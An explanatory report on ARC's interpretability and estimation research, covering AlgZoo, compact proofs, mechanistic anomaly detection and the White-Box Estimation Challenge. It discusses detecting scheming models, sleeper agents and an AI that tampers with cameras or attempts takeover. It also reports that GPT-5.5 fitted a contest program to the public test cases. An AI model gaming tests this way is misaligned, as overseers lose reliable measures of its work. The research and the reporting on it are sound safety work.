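With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a two-neuron network by hand that always identifies the smaller number's position. The first neuron receives each number unchanged, and the second receives its negative. At the second step, each neuron also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. The score for position 0 is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for position 1 is the reverse.

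If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, since ReLU turns −3 into 0. After the second number, the first neuron holds −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the other gets 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the model picks position 0, where the 3 is. For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

The trained model has the same pattern of signs but untidier weights. If x₀ is positive, its two neurons end up holding

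ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and ReLU(rx₀ − x₁),

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. When x₁ is above rx₀, only the first neuron is active and the model correctly picks position 0. When x₁ is below px₀, only the second is active and it correctly picks position 1. In between, both are active and the model in effect compares a₁x₁ with a₀x₀, where a₀ and a₁ depend on the weights. This comparison is exactly right only if a₀ = a₁. Training has made them agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The same thing happens when x₀ is negative.

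All the errors therefore lie in two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin, between the line where a₁x₁ = a₀x₀ and the line where x₁ = x₀. A mismatch of 1/2,048 tilts the first line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Since the inputs are standard normal, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the error rate is

2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The calculation's total surprise is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the amount of selection training had to do.

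The method effectively checks every region in which the model is linear. This is feasible for two steps, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter model, ARC already had to use approximate symmetries to limit the number of checks.

### Stuck at 432 parameters

For the model with 16 neurons, ARC looked for recognisable features instead. It found that neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that takes almost no input from the rest. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or 0 if the result is negative. Given the numbers 1, 3 and 2, they do this:

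| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The sum is always the largest number so far (or 0, if all have been negative). Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this circuit, and two of them compute the largest number so far with one position left out. This is useful because the result is the second-largest number if the omitted position held the largest, and is otherwise unchanged. ARC built a model by hand that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums with 99 per cent accuracy.

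The trained model, however, has 16 neurons, while the handmade one uses 22. ARC described the trained model's first five neurons but did not work out how the small errors in that description add up. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of them to anything in the handmade model. ARC can partly explain how the trained model works, but it cannot derive the 95.3 per cent accuracy from that explanation.

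ARC has set an open challenge to estimate the model's accuracy mechanistically and match sampling. This is quite demanding because one run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the model's accuracy and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. It has also released five more models of the same shape, trained from different seeds.

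ARC said that meeting this standard on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". He also doubted that any existing interpretability method could do it.

At least two outsiders have made progress that others can check. One commenter published a notebook on neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The inputs these neurons receive from the previous step are nearly linear in the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit explains 99.2 per cent of the variance. The commenter had not yet looked at most of the other neurons.

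Martin Keane studied how the model reads out its answer. The hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and its angle encodes the position. A second signal, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane also found that the model is always right when the other numbers are all set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers.

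Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, and pointed out that any correlations would have to be deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane replied with public code that predicts the final state given which neurons are active at each step. The code does not estimate the accuracy, and Keane was unsure whether it followed the brief. Both outsiders are clearly skilled at this kind of work, but much like ARC, they produced a good description of parts of the model without an estimate of its accuracy.

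AlgZoo also suggests that ARC does not work only on theory. Zihao Chen trained the 432-parameter model and was the first to analyse it. Matolcsi, who was at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, said its daily work was largely empirical and similar to interpretability by the end of that time. But ARC regards such analysis by hand as a warm-up. It wants an algorithm to do the analysis, and Christiano said he was prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

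### Proofs about a model that finds the maximum

A larger group did hands-on work of this kind in the compact-proofs project. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention. They used this to develop 102 ways of proving a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

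| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining error terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs are less accurate because they rely on worst-case assumptions. A hundred unrelated errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 unless it shows that the errors can't all have the same sign. In one case, Gross and colleagues' worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suggested replacing worst cases with typical ones.

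Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, took that approach in the heuristic explanation described earlier. He treated the estimator and the explanation it was supposed to receive as one object because he found it confusing to separate them. His closer estimates therefore don't test whether a general estimator can use advice about a particular network.

ARC funded the project, and Christiano provided the initial support and advised throughout. Eight people wrote the paper, several of whom came together through a mentorship programme in Cambridge. The paper gave ARC a clear demonstration of why it thinks proofs will not work for large networks.

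Other researchers have extended the method. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of models trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines the MLP layer, which the first project had left out, and finds that in a network trained on modular addition this layer approximately computes an integral.

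All of these depend on a person understanding each model first. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a team including Gross tried to remove that step with crosscoders, which learn a single set of features that describes a network's activations across many layers. They derived a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof and tried it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but uninformative for the whole model.

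One error term in the recipe, which measures how much features interfere with each other, proved useful on its own. When the team penalised this interference while training the crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60 per cent of the layer's performance, up from 10 per cent. This work could go ahead without ARC first solving its own problem, but it is less clear whether it helps ARC, because the features come from sampled activations, which a mechanistic estimator may not be able to rely on.

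### Will the search explain scheming?

ARC ultimately wants a search, perhaps by gradient descent, to find explanations while a model trains. Matolcsi's main objection is that such a search could explain too much or too little. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both, and a search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory. A search allowed to accept facts without explaining them might accept that the model behaves nicely whenever asked to, and never discover that the model is scheming, or behaving well only to gain power later.

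Matolcsi called this the problem of capacity allocation and said ARC had no good plan for solving it. A slow but reliable catastrophe detector might help, since the search could work backwards from the detector to the parts of the model that matter. But he didn't know how to do that either.

An early commenter answered that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A language model learns to memorise some facts and derive others from general principles without anyone specifying which. With the right loss function, a search for explanations might assume only what the model itself assumes. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find something that performs well, which a scheming model does. The search has the harder task of explaining the scheming, even though this doesn't help explain the model's good performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't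 matter for performance either.

A researcher then at ARC also replied that the plan's best justification was a more limited goal, developing a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. After some discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would also have to deal with facts learned from data.

A much bolder reply came in 2026 from someone who was "back at ARC". This was almost certainly Christiano, the only researcher known to have returned that year, whose announcement drew the same distinction as the reply between learning about the environment and testing computational machinery. He wrote that ARC no longer needs to choose what to explain about a model's internals. For a network with a trillion parameters, it now hopes to find one explanation, about as long as the network's list of parameters, that captures everything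 the network gained from training. The estimator could then answer typical questions about the network, handling unstructured details by using more computation instead of a longer explanation.

On this view, scheming gets explained because it is learned machinery like any other. The search also couldn't just include "the model always behaves nicely" as a bare fact about the data, because it would be biased toward simple facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and Christiano would aim for roughly those that the model has learned.

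Matolcsi worried that the search would explain the wrong things. Christiano's solution, to explain everything the model has learned, answers that objection, but he acknowledged that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. It also makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure in a purely computational task by calling something a brute fact. The 432-parameter model performs such a task. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

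### Anomaly detection

ARC also intended explanations to support mechanistic anomaly detection, which would judge individual outputs. In one formulation, ARC would first find an explanation π that accounts for the model's low average loss in training, then use the same π to estimate the loss on a new input. If that estimate is high, the usual reasons for good performance do not apply, and the input deserves suspicion even when the output looks fine. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond that is monitored by cameras. If the AI tampers with the cameras, they still show the diamond, but not for the usual reason.

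Winer thinks that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The idea is a low priority because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and because ARC first has to understand why models get low loss. Christiano gave a similar reason in *Returning to ARC*, where he said that finding explanations is probably the bottleneck, so the team has not spent much time on this use of them.

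Matolcsi pointed out a problem that would remain even if explanations could be found. People often explain events by citing goals. For example, there will be food in the shop tomorrow because the staff want to stock the shelves and are good at it. Similarly, an explanation of the diamond might be that the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond and is very competent. That explanation also holds when the AI tampers with the cameras, so the tampering would not look anomalous. Matolcsi never learned how much of this kind of reasoning ARC would allow.

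Christiano's reply addressed only the version of the problem in which the AI builds a second AI to do the job. He said that the first AI may not know whether the second is aligned, and that ARC's methods offer no guarantee about every future system. That seems fair, but it leaves open how to rule out an explanation based on the first AI's own goals. The ARC researcher who had replied earlier listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

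A good estimator might partly replace a separate theory of anomalies. Christiano suggested using it to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This estimate should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt, unless the model could also deceive the investigators. To cover that case, ARC would need a way to refer to the diamond itself and not just to what people observe. Christiano described his ideas about this as far from complete.

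Experimenters have begun testing anomaly detectors before the theory is complete. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' internal values on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions.

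They measured the probability that a detector gives a random Bob case a higher score than a random Alice case, so guessing would score 0.5. With access to unlabelled test data, their best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. On Llama, the average score was below 0.8 for every non-arithmetic task and close to chance for many of them. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

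Johnston and colleagues also found a flaw in the original test. It used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. When they added more names and reserved some for the test, most tasks became harder, some much harder. They concluded that such detectors might be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones.

These detectors look for statistical outliers, and most of them contain no explanation of why the model normally does well, so the experiment tests a simpler substitute for ARC's idea. An outside proposal on LessWrong tries to connect the two by using an explanation to choose which correlations between activations to track, then flagging activations that are improbable under the resulting statistical model. Its author left open how to measure the surprise of an explanation, and noted that fitting the distribution directly to sampled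 activations reproduces the standard outlier detector. The crosscoder team has reported early signs that interactions between features are unusually strong in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger.

### What can start before the theory is ready

An experimenter could start on the AlgZoo challenge today, because the models are public and anyone can measure the error of an attempt. ARC expects a solution to be an algorithm that combines feature analysis with case-by-case checking, but nobody has designed that algorithm. ARC would probably value a crude program that gives tolerable estimates for all six models of that shape more than another hand-drawn map of the neurons. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks trained on different tasks.

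Work on proofs and outlier detectors can also go ahead with little from ARC, though ARC mostly learns from it about the limits of alternatives to its own approach. Better tests for anomaly detection may stay useful for longer than the current detectors, since any future method will need to be tested on cases that can't be solved just by reading a name in the prompt.

It is less clear how watching structure form during training would fit into ARC's programme. It would be routine for an empirical researcher to retrain an AlgZoo model, save it at every step and see when a circuit like that of neurons 2 and 4 appears. But until ARC knows what its advice should look like, it can't tell that researcher what to record, and the result might be a description of the training run that no estimator can use.

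The search for explanations by gradient descent can't begin until the same question is answered, because it needs a format for candidate explanations and a loss function to rank them. ARC's approach to anomaly detection needs the explanations themselves. Christiano expects that once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, it could quickly test its ideas about real-world data, which would give experimenters plenty of work. For now, that work depends on explaining networks like the one with 432 parameters.

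## The public contest and the use of AI to do the research

Anyone can measure how accurately an algorithm estimates a random network's average output, so ARC could give this problem to outsiders without teaching them its theory. In May 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, and asked entrants to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs.

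ARC had offered prizes before, but for problems it calls more pedagogical or less central to its research. The new contest was about the "base case" from which ARC hopes to work up to trained networks. ARC said its algorithms break down as networks get deeper, and it was very confident that significant improvements were possible.

### Sixty-five thousand runs

An entrant submits a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every unit when the inputs are standard normal. Only the estimates for the last layer affect the ranking. The organisers compare them with averages over about a billion random inputs. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* defines the score as

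score = squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the amount of computation the program used and B is its budget. Both are counts of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Lower scores are better. If a program goes over budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

The contest had three stages. The sizes and budgets come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

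| Stage | Width | Layers | FLOPs for one run | Budget in FLOPs | Runs within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 1.05 million | 68 billion | About 65,000 |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 4.19 million | 272 billion | About 65,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 33.6 million | 2,199 billion | 65,536 |

A layer of n units multiplies its inputs by an n × n matrix, which takes about n² multiplications and n² additions. One run of a Phase 2 network therefore takes 2 × 1,024² × 16 = 2²⁵ FLOPs, and the budget of 2⁴¹ is enough for 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs.

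Plain sampling has the same expected score whether an entrant spends the whole budget or only a tenth of it, because halving the number of runs doubles the expected squared error but also halves C/B. Each stage therefore has a single sampling score to beat. ARC allowed sampling, although it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

The prizes came to $50,000 for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2, with small extra awards for helping other participants. The total is about the lowest annual salary ARC has advertised for one researcher. In each phase, four-fifths of the money was for the three best scores and one-fifth for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas that improve on known methods. ARC said in the guidelines that it was less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and "opaque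 LLM-optimized code".

### Sampling wins at depth 32

The best warm-up entries seem to have been variants of ARC's algorithm, combined with learned networks that took its estimates as input. In Phase 1, the contest's networks were four times deeper, and sampling became the dominant approach.

Much of what outsiders can know about Phase 1 comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). Its author, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 entrants, surveyed the methods that others had published. The census reports that the gain from ARC's third-order algorithm fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

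The strongest published methods spread their samples more evenly. In these networks, doubling an input doubles every output, so a program can average over the lengths of the inputs exactly and only has to sample their directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one way to do this, using a fixed set of about 66,000 directions from a construction called a Kerdock design. Another team independently arrived at the same set.

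*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes the team's two entries. One compared evenly spread samples with a mechanistic estimate at the ninth layer and used the difference to correct the final average, which reduced the error by about 18 per cent. The other used no sampling. The table gives scores in billionths.

| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best surviving public score | Unpublished | 18 | 35 times better |
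| Team Puffi, hybrid | Even samples, mechanistic correction | 91 | 7 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Even samples | 155 | 4 times better |
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 647 | |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | Cumulant propagation | 1,650 | 2.6 times worse |

One participant, whom ARC had not supervised, proved that in the limit of very wide networks, no other fixed set of inputs of the same size can do more than about 0.02 per cent better than even sampling, provided that every direction has a non-negative weight. The proof uses computer-checked arithmetic. But the result probably does little for ARC's programme, because evenly spread inputs can miss a hidden trigger just as random ones can.

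Team Puffi's mechanistic entry is closer to what ARC wanted. The team used algebra from cosmology to approximate the fourth-order cumulants without storing them. On 30 test networks, the entry's last-layer error was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm. It was also about twice as accurate as the fourth-order algorithm while using roughly a two-hundredth of the compute. However, its error was eight times that of the evenly spread samples, and it was far from winning a score prize.

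The scoring gave entrants a good reason to abandon such work. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one competitor started with a mechanistic estimator and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

Another entrant, trim_qewas, tried to find out how good a mechanistic method could be at this depth by replacing the estimates inside such a program with their true values and measuring how much the score improved. With the true mean of every unit and covariance of every pair at each layer, the score was 55 billionths. Adding the true third- and fourth-order cumulants of individual units lowered it to about 8 billionths.

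These results first seemed to rule out mechanistic methods at the top of the public board, where the two best entries scored about 0.1 and 1.5 billionths. The organisers later removed both entries, and a score of 8 billionths would beat the best remaining entry's 18. Phase 1 therefore shows that nobody had a way to calculate those statistics accurately enough within the budget, not that mechanistic estimation is hopeless at depth 32.

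### A friendlier shape

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd said that the best Phase 1 methods were mostly variations of sampling, and that the new shape should make cumulant propagation more competitive.

ARC's theory suggests how large this effect could be. Wu and colleagues conjectured that the squared error of their method is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L layers of width n. The ratio L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, so with K = 3 the bound becomes 512 times smaller. The change does not improve sampling by a comparable amount. By this measure, the Phase 2 networks are easier than the warm-up networks, which had a ratio of 1/32.

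Experiments by jamesrahenry support the same conclusion. They compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling across widths and depths, and Phase 1's width and depth were almost exactly at the break-even point. At width 1,024, the analytic method stayed ahead until at least 48 layers.

Mechanistic methods did far better in Phase 2. *Everything we tried*, a post by 504aldo, gives the best account of one, and it disclosed a competitive entry while the contest was still running. 504aldo worked alone and ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Scores are again in billionths.

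| Phase 2 entry | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Public leader on 10 September (method unpublished) | 2.7 | About 440 times better |
| 504aldo (third-order cumulants, approximate fourth-order) | 5.4 | About 220 times better |
| ARC's covariance propagation, supplied as an example | 393 | About 3 times better |
| Plain sampling | About 1,200 | |

504aldo started from ARC's third-order algorithm. Each layer of ReLUs makes the values less normal, and the algorithm carries every layer's contribution forward separately. At the Phase 2 size, this would take 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo made it affordable and more accurate in four steps:

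1. Rearranging the algebra reduced the work of carrying one contribution through one layer from about seven large matrix multiplications to four, with the same result.
2. Most of the useful fourth-order information turned out to be close to a multiple of the covariance matrix, with a single multiplier for each layer. Using this shortcut halved the error at almost no cost, whereas tracking the information in full would have taken nearly the whole budget.
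3. Contributions from much earlier layers are concentrated in relatively few directions, so the program compresses them. This and some smaller savings reduced the cost from 48 to 37 per cent of the budget.
4. Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the ordinary method, together with better batching, brought the cost down to 25 per cent.

The last step is good engineering but doesn't improve our understanding of neural networks. The shortcut in step 2 is more interesting, partly because nobody knows why it works. 504aldo fitted the multipliers on eight public networks. By ARC's standard, a mechanistic estimator can't rely on a pattern found in eight networks holding in a ninth, so someone would have to derive the rule from the structure of random networks. That is a well-defined problem for a theorist, as is a similar puzzle from Phase 1. Multiplying a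 simple mechanistic estimate by about 0.992 reduced its error to roughly a third. Several teams found nearly the same number, but none could derive it.

Other entrants used the post within weeks. One counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's program under other people's accounts. Another improved the score by about 3.5 per cent with a one-line change to the Strassen step. A third tested the covariance rule in a different program, where it failed. The two entrants had measured different objects, and 504aldo's write-up had confused the covariance before the ReLU with the covariance after it. 504aldo corrected the write-up, and ARC did not have to pay for this checking.

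ARC did not learn how to handle depth, which was what it most wanted to know. The organisers instead switched to networks far wider than they are deep, where depth is less of a difficulty. These are arguably more relevant to the long-term goal, since large language models have a similar shape (GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288). But the contest networks are random, and a shortcut that depends on how random networks behave on average might well fail on trained ones.

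These scores aren't final, because the organisers decide the prizes by running selected entries on fresh networks. One entrant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, and ARC's blog listed no results as of 12 November. AIcrowd has promised a report on the final ranking and the methods, and has provisionally scheduled a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS for 11–12 December.

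### Gaming the counter

Before the contest began, ARC warned that its tool for counting FLOPs was "definitely hackable", for example by changing numbers in memory. Entrants were responsible for making sure that their programs, including any code written by AI, did not do this.

In Phase 1 a program could do some of its calculations outside the counter, but each second of this counted as 100 billion FLOPs, so small programming details could add a lot to its total. One entry spent 0.4 per cent of its running time outside the counter, and that time made up 12 per cent of its FLOP total. Entrants put a lot of effort into reducing this overhead. One entrant, mliston, found that the counter missed the additions in certain large multiplications, which roughly doubled the number of samples a program could take within its FLOP limit. mliston used the bug, then reported it and declared the resulting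 score invalid.

Entrants could also exploit the public test networks. Phase 1 graded each entry on 50 public and 50 private networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a submission that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. This would be very unlikely unless the program treated the public networks differently. The public networks were also unusually easy. When a participant drew random sets from the full collection, only about one in 500 was as easy.

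AI systems found such openings too. A participant called violeta noticed a sudden improvement in a program that GPT-5.5 was developing and asked a second model to check it. The second model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test cases. In response, violeta set up further checks and told the agents not to fit to the tests. When another model, Fable, later generated its own test cases, violeta banned using such cases for evaluation.

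The Phase 2 rules ban all substantial computation outside the counter. Programs may use only the counter's own functions and the standard Python library, with at most 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. AIcrowd checks every submission automatically, uses AI agents to examine suspicious ones, and passes unresolved cases to a person. It also cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10, which makes it harder to learn about the test networks by trial and error.

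Participants reported further billing errors during Phase 2, and the organisers planned to correct them and regrade the affected entries before teams chose their final submissions. Because the contest used a numerical score, ARC did not have to supervise each entrant, but someone still had to keep the score reliable, and AIcrowd did most of that work.

### Who did the research?

ARC encouraged entrants to use AI as much as they liked. It wanted to see how far language models could get on one of ARC's own problems, but doubted whether it could learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI.

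504aldo reported that Claude had written every line of the estimator, the test scripts and the research log, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. They reached the top ten within about three weeks of the start of Phase 2, and recorded some 90 findings and 25 failed ideas along the way. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page Phase 1 report, used "billions of tokens" and never opened a code editor. Another listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. According to jamesrahenry, nearly every late write-up disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction.

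Participants describe their own roles differently. 504aldo's account reads like a research manager's. One Phase 1 participant, who had mostly asked AI systems to try long lists of ideas, felt "kind of worthless" and thought that a better intuitive grasp of the problem might have led to new concepts.

These reports may not be typical. Only about twenty Phase 1 participants published their findings, and one of them counted 864 graded entries, almost all undocumented, that scored better than their own. Competitors have little reason to publish a winning method before the prizes are decided, so a human expert working mostly by hand may have the best entry.

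Using more AI agents also doesn't necessarily produce more independent ideas. Many teams arrived at similar designs, which the 82-page report tentatively attributes partly to their use of the same few models. If that is right, a hundred entrants using Claude would try fewer approaches than a hundred mathematicians with different training. A mixed group is more likely to make contributions like Team Puffi's use of cosmology.

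It is also not always obvious which parts of an AI-assisted design matter. One team built a network around a learned attention mechanism and trained it on about half a million random MLPs to improve the mechanistic estimates. After roughly ninety experiments, the team deleted the mechanism, which had used 61 per cent of the computation, and found that the predictions hardly changed.

### Automating the team

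ARC used the contest partly to try out "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means repeatedly changing an algorithm and keeping the changes that improve a score. It said it was excited that it could now make progress on some core problems this way, and it wanted to be ready to take full advantage as language models got better at it.

In 2026 Christiano advertised for an automation lead who would build on that. *Returning to ARC* describes an engineer and project manager who would build better tools, make the team's use of AI more systematic, secure access to models and computing power, and make sure that "we are automating ourselves as quickly as possible". At the time, automation at ARC mostly meant researchers working with a lot of AI assistance.

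Recent results in mathematics suggest that this is a sensible aim. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published both the proof and a version that a computer can check, as it reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier (December 2026) described this result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. The Fourier transform problem is quite close in form to ARC's, since solving it requires a faster algorithm and a proof of how much computation that algorithm needs.

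AI systems have also done well at experimental alignment research when they had a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

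AI models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is only about two standard errors above guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it. The labels are opinions, and humans often disagree with them too. Still, these results show no sign that progress in mathematics has improved the models' research judgement.

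ARC has work of both kinds.

| Task | How ARC could check an AI system's attempt |
|---|---|
| Design an estimator for another type of random network | Measure its error and count its operations |
| Prove a bound on an estimator's error | Check the proof by computer |
| Speed up the code for cumulant propagation | Compare the outputs and time both versions |
| Estimate the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter model | Compare with the measured accuracy over many noisy copies, then examine the method |
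| Find a counterexample to a proposed definition | Work through the example |
| Define "mechanistic" | No agreed test |
| Decide what form an explanation should take | No test until an algorithm can use one |
| State a precise conjecture about anomaly detection | Judgement |
| Choose the next problem, or abandon an approach | Judgement, and perhaps months of work |

The tasks near the top are also the ones that ARC could most easily give to new people. An AI system can start on them the same day, without a ten-week trial, and ARC can run many copies at once. Recruits who only carry out well-specified instructions have probably lost most of their advantage on these tasks. It is harder to replace someone who can tell that a promising result depends on a loophole, or think of the experiment that exposes a useless component.

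Even the theoretical work isn't all difficult. ARC's first version of its matching sampling principle was flawed because an explanation could simply contain the answer. An AI system might well find a flaw like this, and a researcher could confirm it in minutes. Repairing the definition without losing its purpose takes more judgement. Christiano thinks AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, even while they speed up other work.

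This makes the theorists' slow work on definitions more valuable, because a good definition can turn a vague aim into a task that AI can work on. Once ARC had decided to compete with sampling, it could define a score, and within months outside contestants and their AI agents had improved ARC's algorithms for wide random networks.

ARC has no equally good score for trained networks. A program could score well in a contest on such networks by learning from thousands of similar ones what their outputs tend to be, without analysing the one it was given. In the AlgZoo challenge too, someone has to inspect a successful program to see whether it found an explanation. Until ARC can specify precisely how to test for an explanation, automating the search will leave its researchers with more candidate explanations to read.

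## Arguments for and against adding experimental researchers

ARC could hire more people to read those candidate explanations and run the tests. Whether this would speed up the programme depends partly on how much extra people and experiments help while the theory is unfinished, which is a wider question in the alignment field.

### Research that more people can't speed up

Time is scarcer than labour, argued Nate Soares in 2022, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another theory group in Berkeley. In the toy model in *A note about differential technological development*, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on in parallel. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 consecutive years. The research therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people join. If powerful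 AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years would leave too little, even if researchers finished all 900 of the parallel person-years in exchange.

Soares was arguing against people who speed up AI to have better models to study, not against hiring experimenters. But he also gave a rule of thumb that applies to ARC, which is that research is easier to divide among people the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, and has to be done more in sequence the more it depends on having the right concepts. In the worst case, a new generation has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone sees past its mistakes.

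ARC's work on definitions fits the description of serial research well, but its work on estimators for random networks doesn't, and Winer would be happy for academics to take on the latter. Soares's toy model can't show how much of the programme is serial, because he chose its numbers for illustration.

The argument also assumes that researchers know which serial problem to work on. Importance sampling beat ARC's methods on language models, which helped persuade the team to move to random networks. If the theorists had spent another year on language models instead, hiring more people later could not have recovered that year. An experiment can therefore save serial time if it comes early enough to change what the theorists do.

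### What a newcomer costs

Suppose ARC's next result needs six months of serial work by one theorist, followed by 30 person-months of work that the whole team can share. A team of five would finish in 12 months, and hiring five more people would cut that to nine. But if the theorist spends two days a week supervising the new hires, the serial part takes ten months instead of six and the whole job takes 13, a month longer than if ARC had hired no one.

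These figures are invented, and the result depends on who supervises the newcomers. Most of the gain remains if the supervisor is someone whose work the others aren't waiting for. With only five researchers, ARC may not always have such a person.

Unsettled definitions are another argument against adding experimental researchers, since an experiment can lose much of its value when the theorists change what they are looking for. For example, ARC's 2024 method for language models would not count as mechanistic today. An engineer less involved in ARC's daily discussions would need someone to explain such a change, while a theorist who takes part in them would notice it as it happened.

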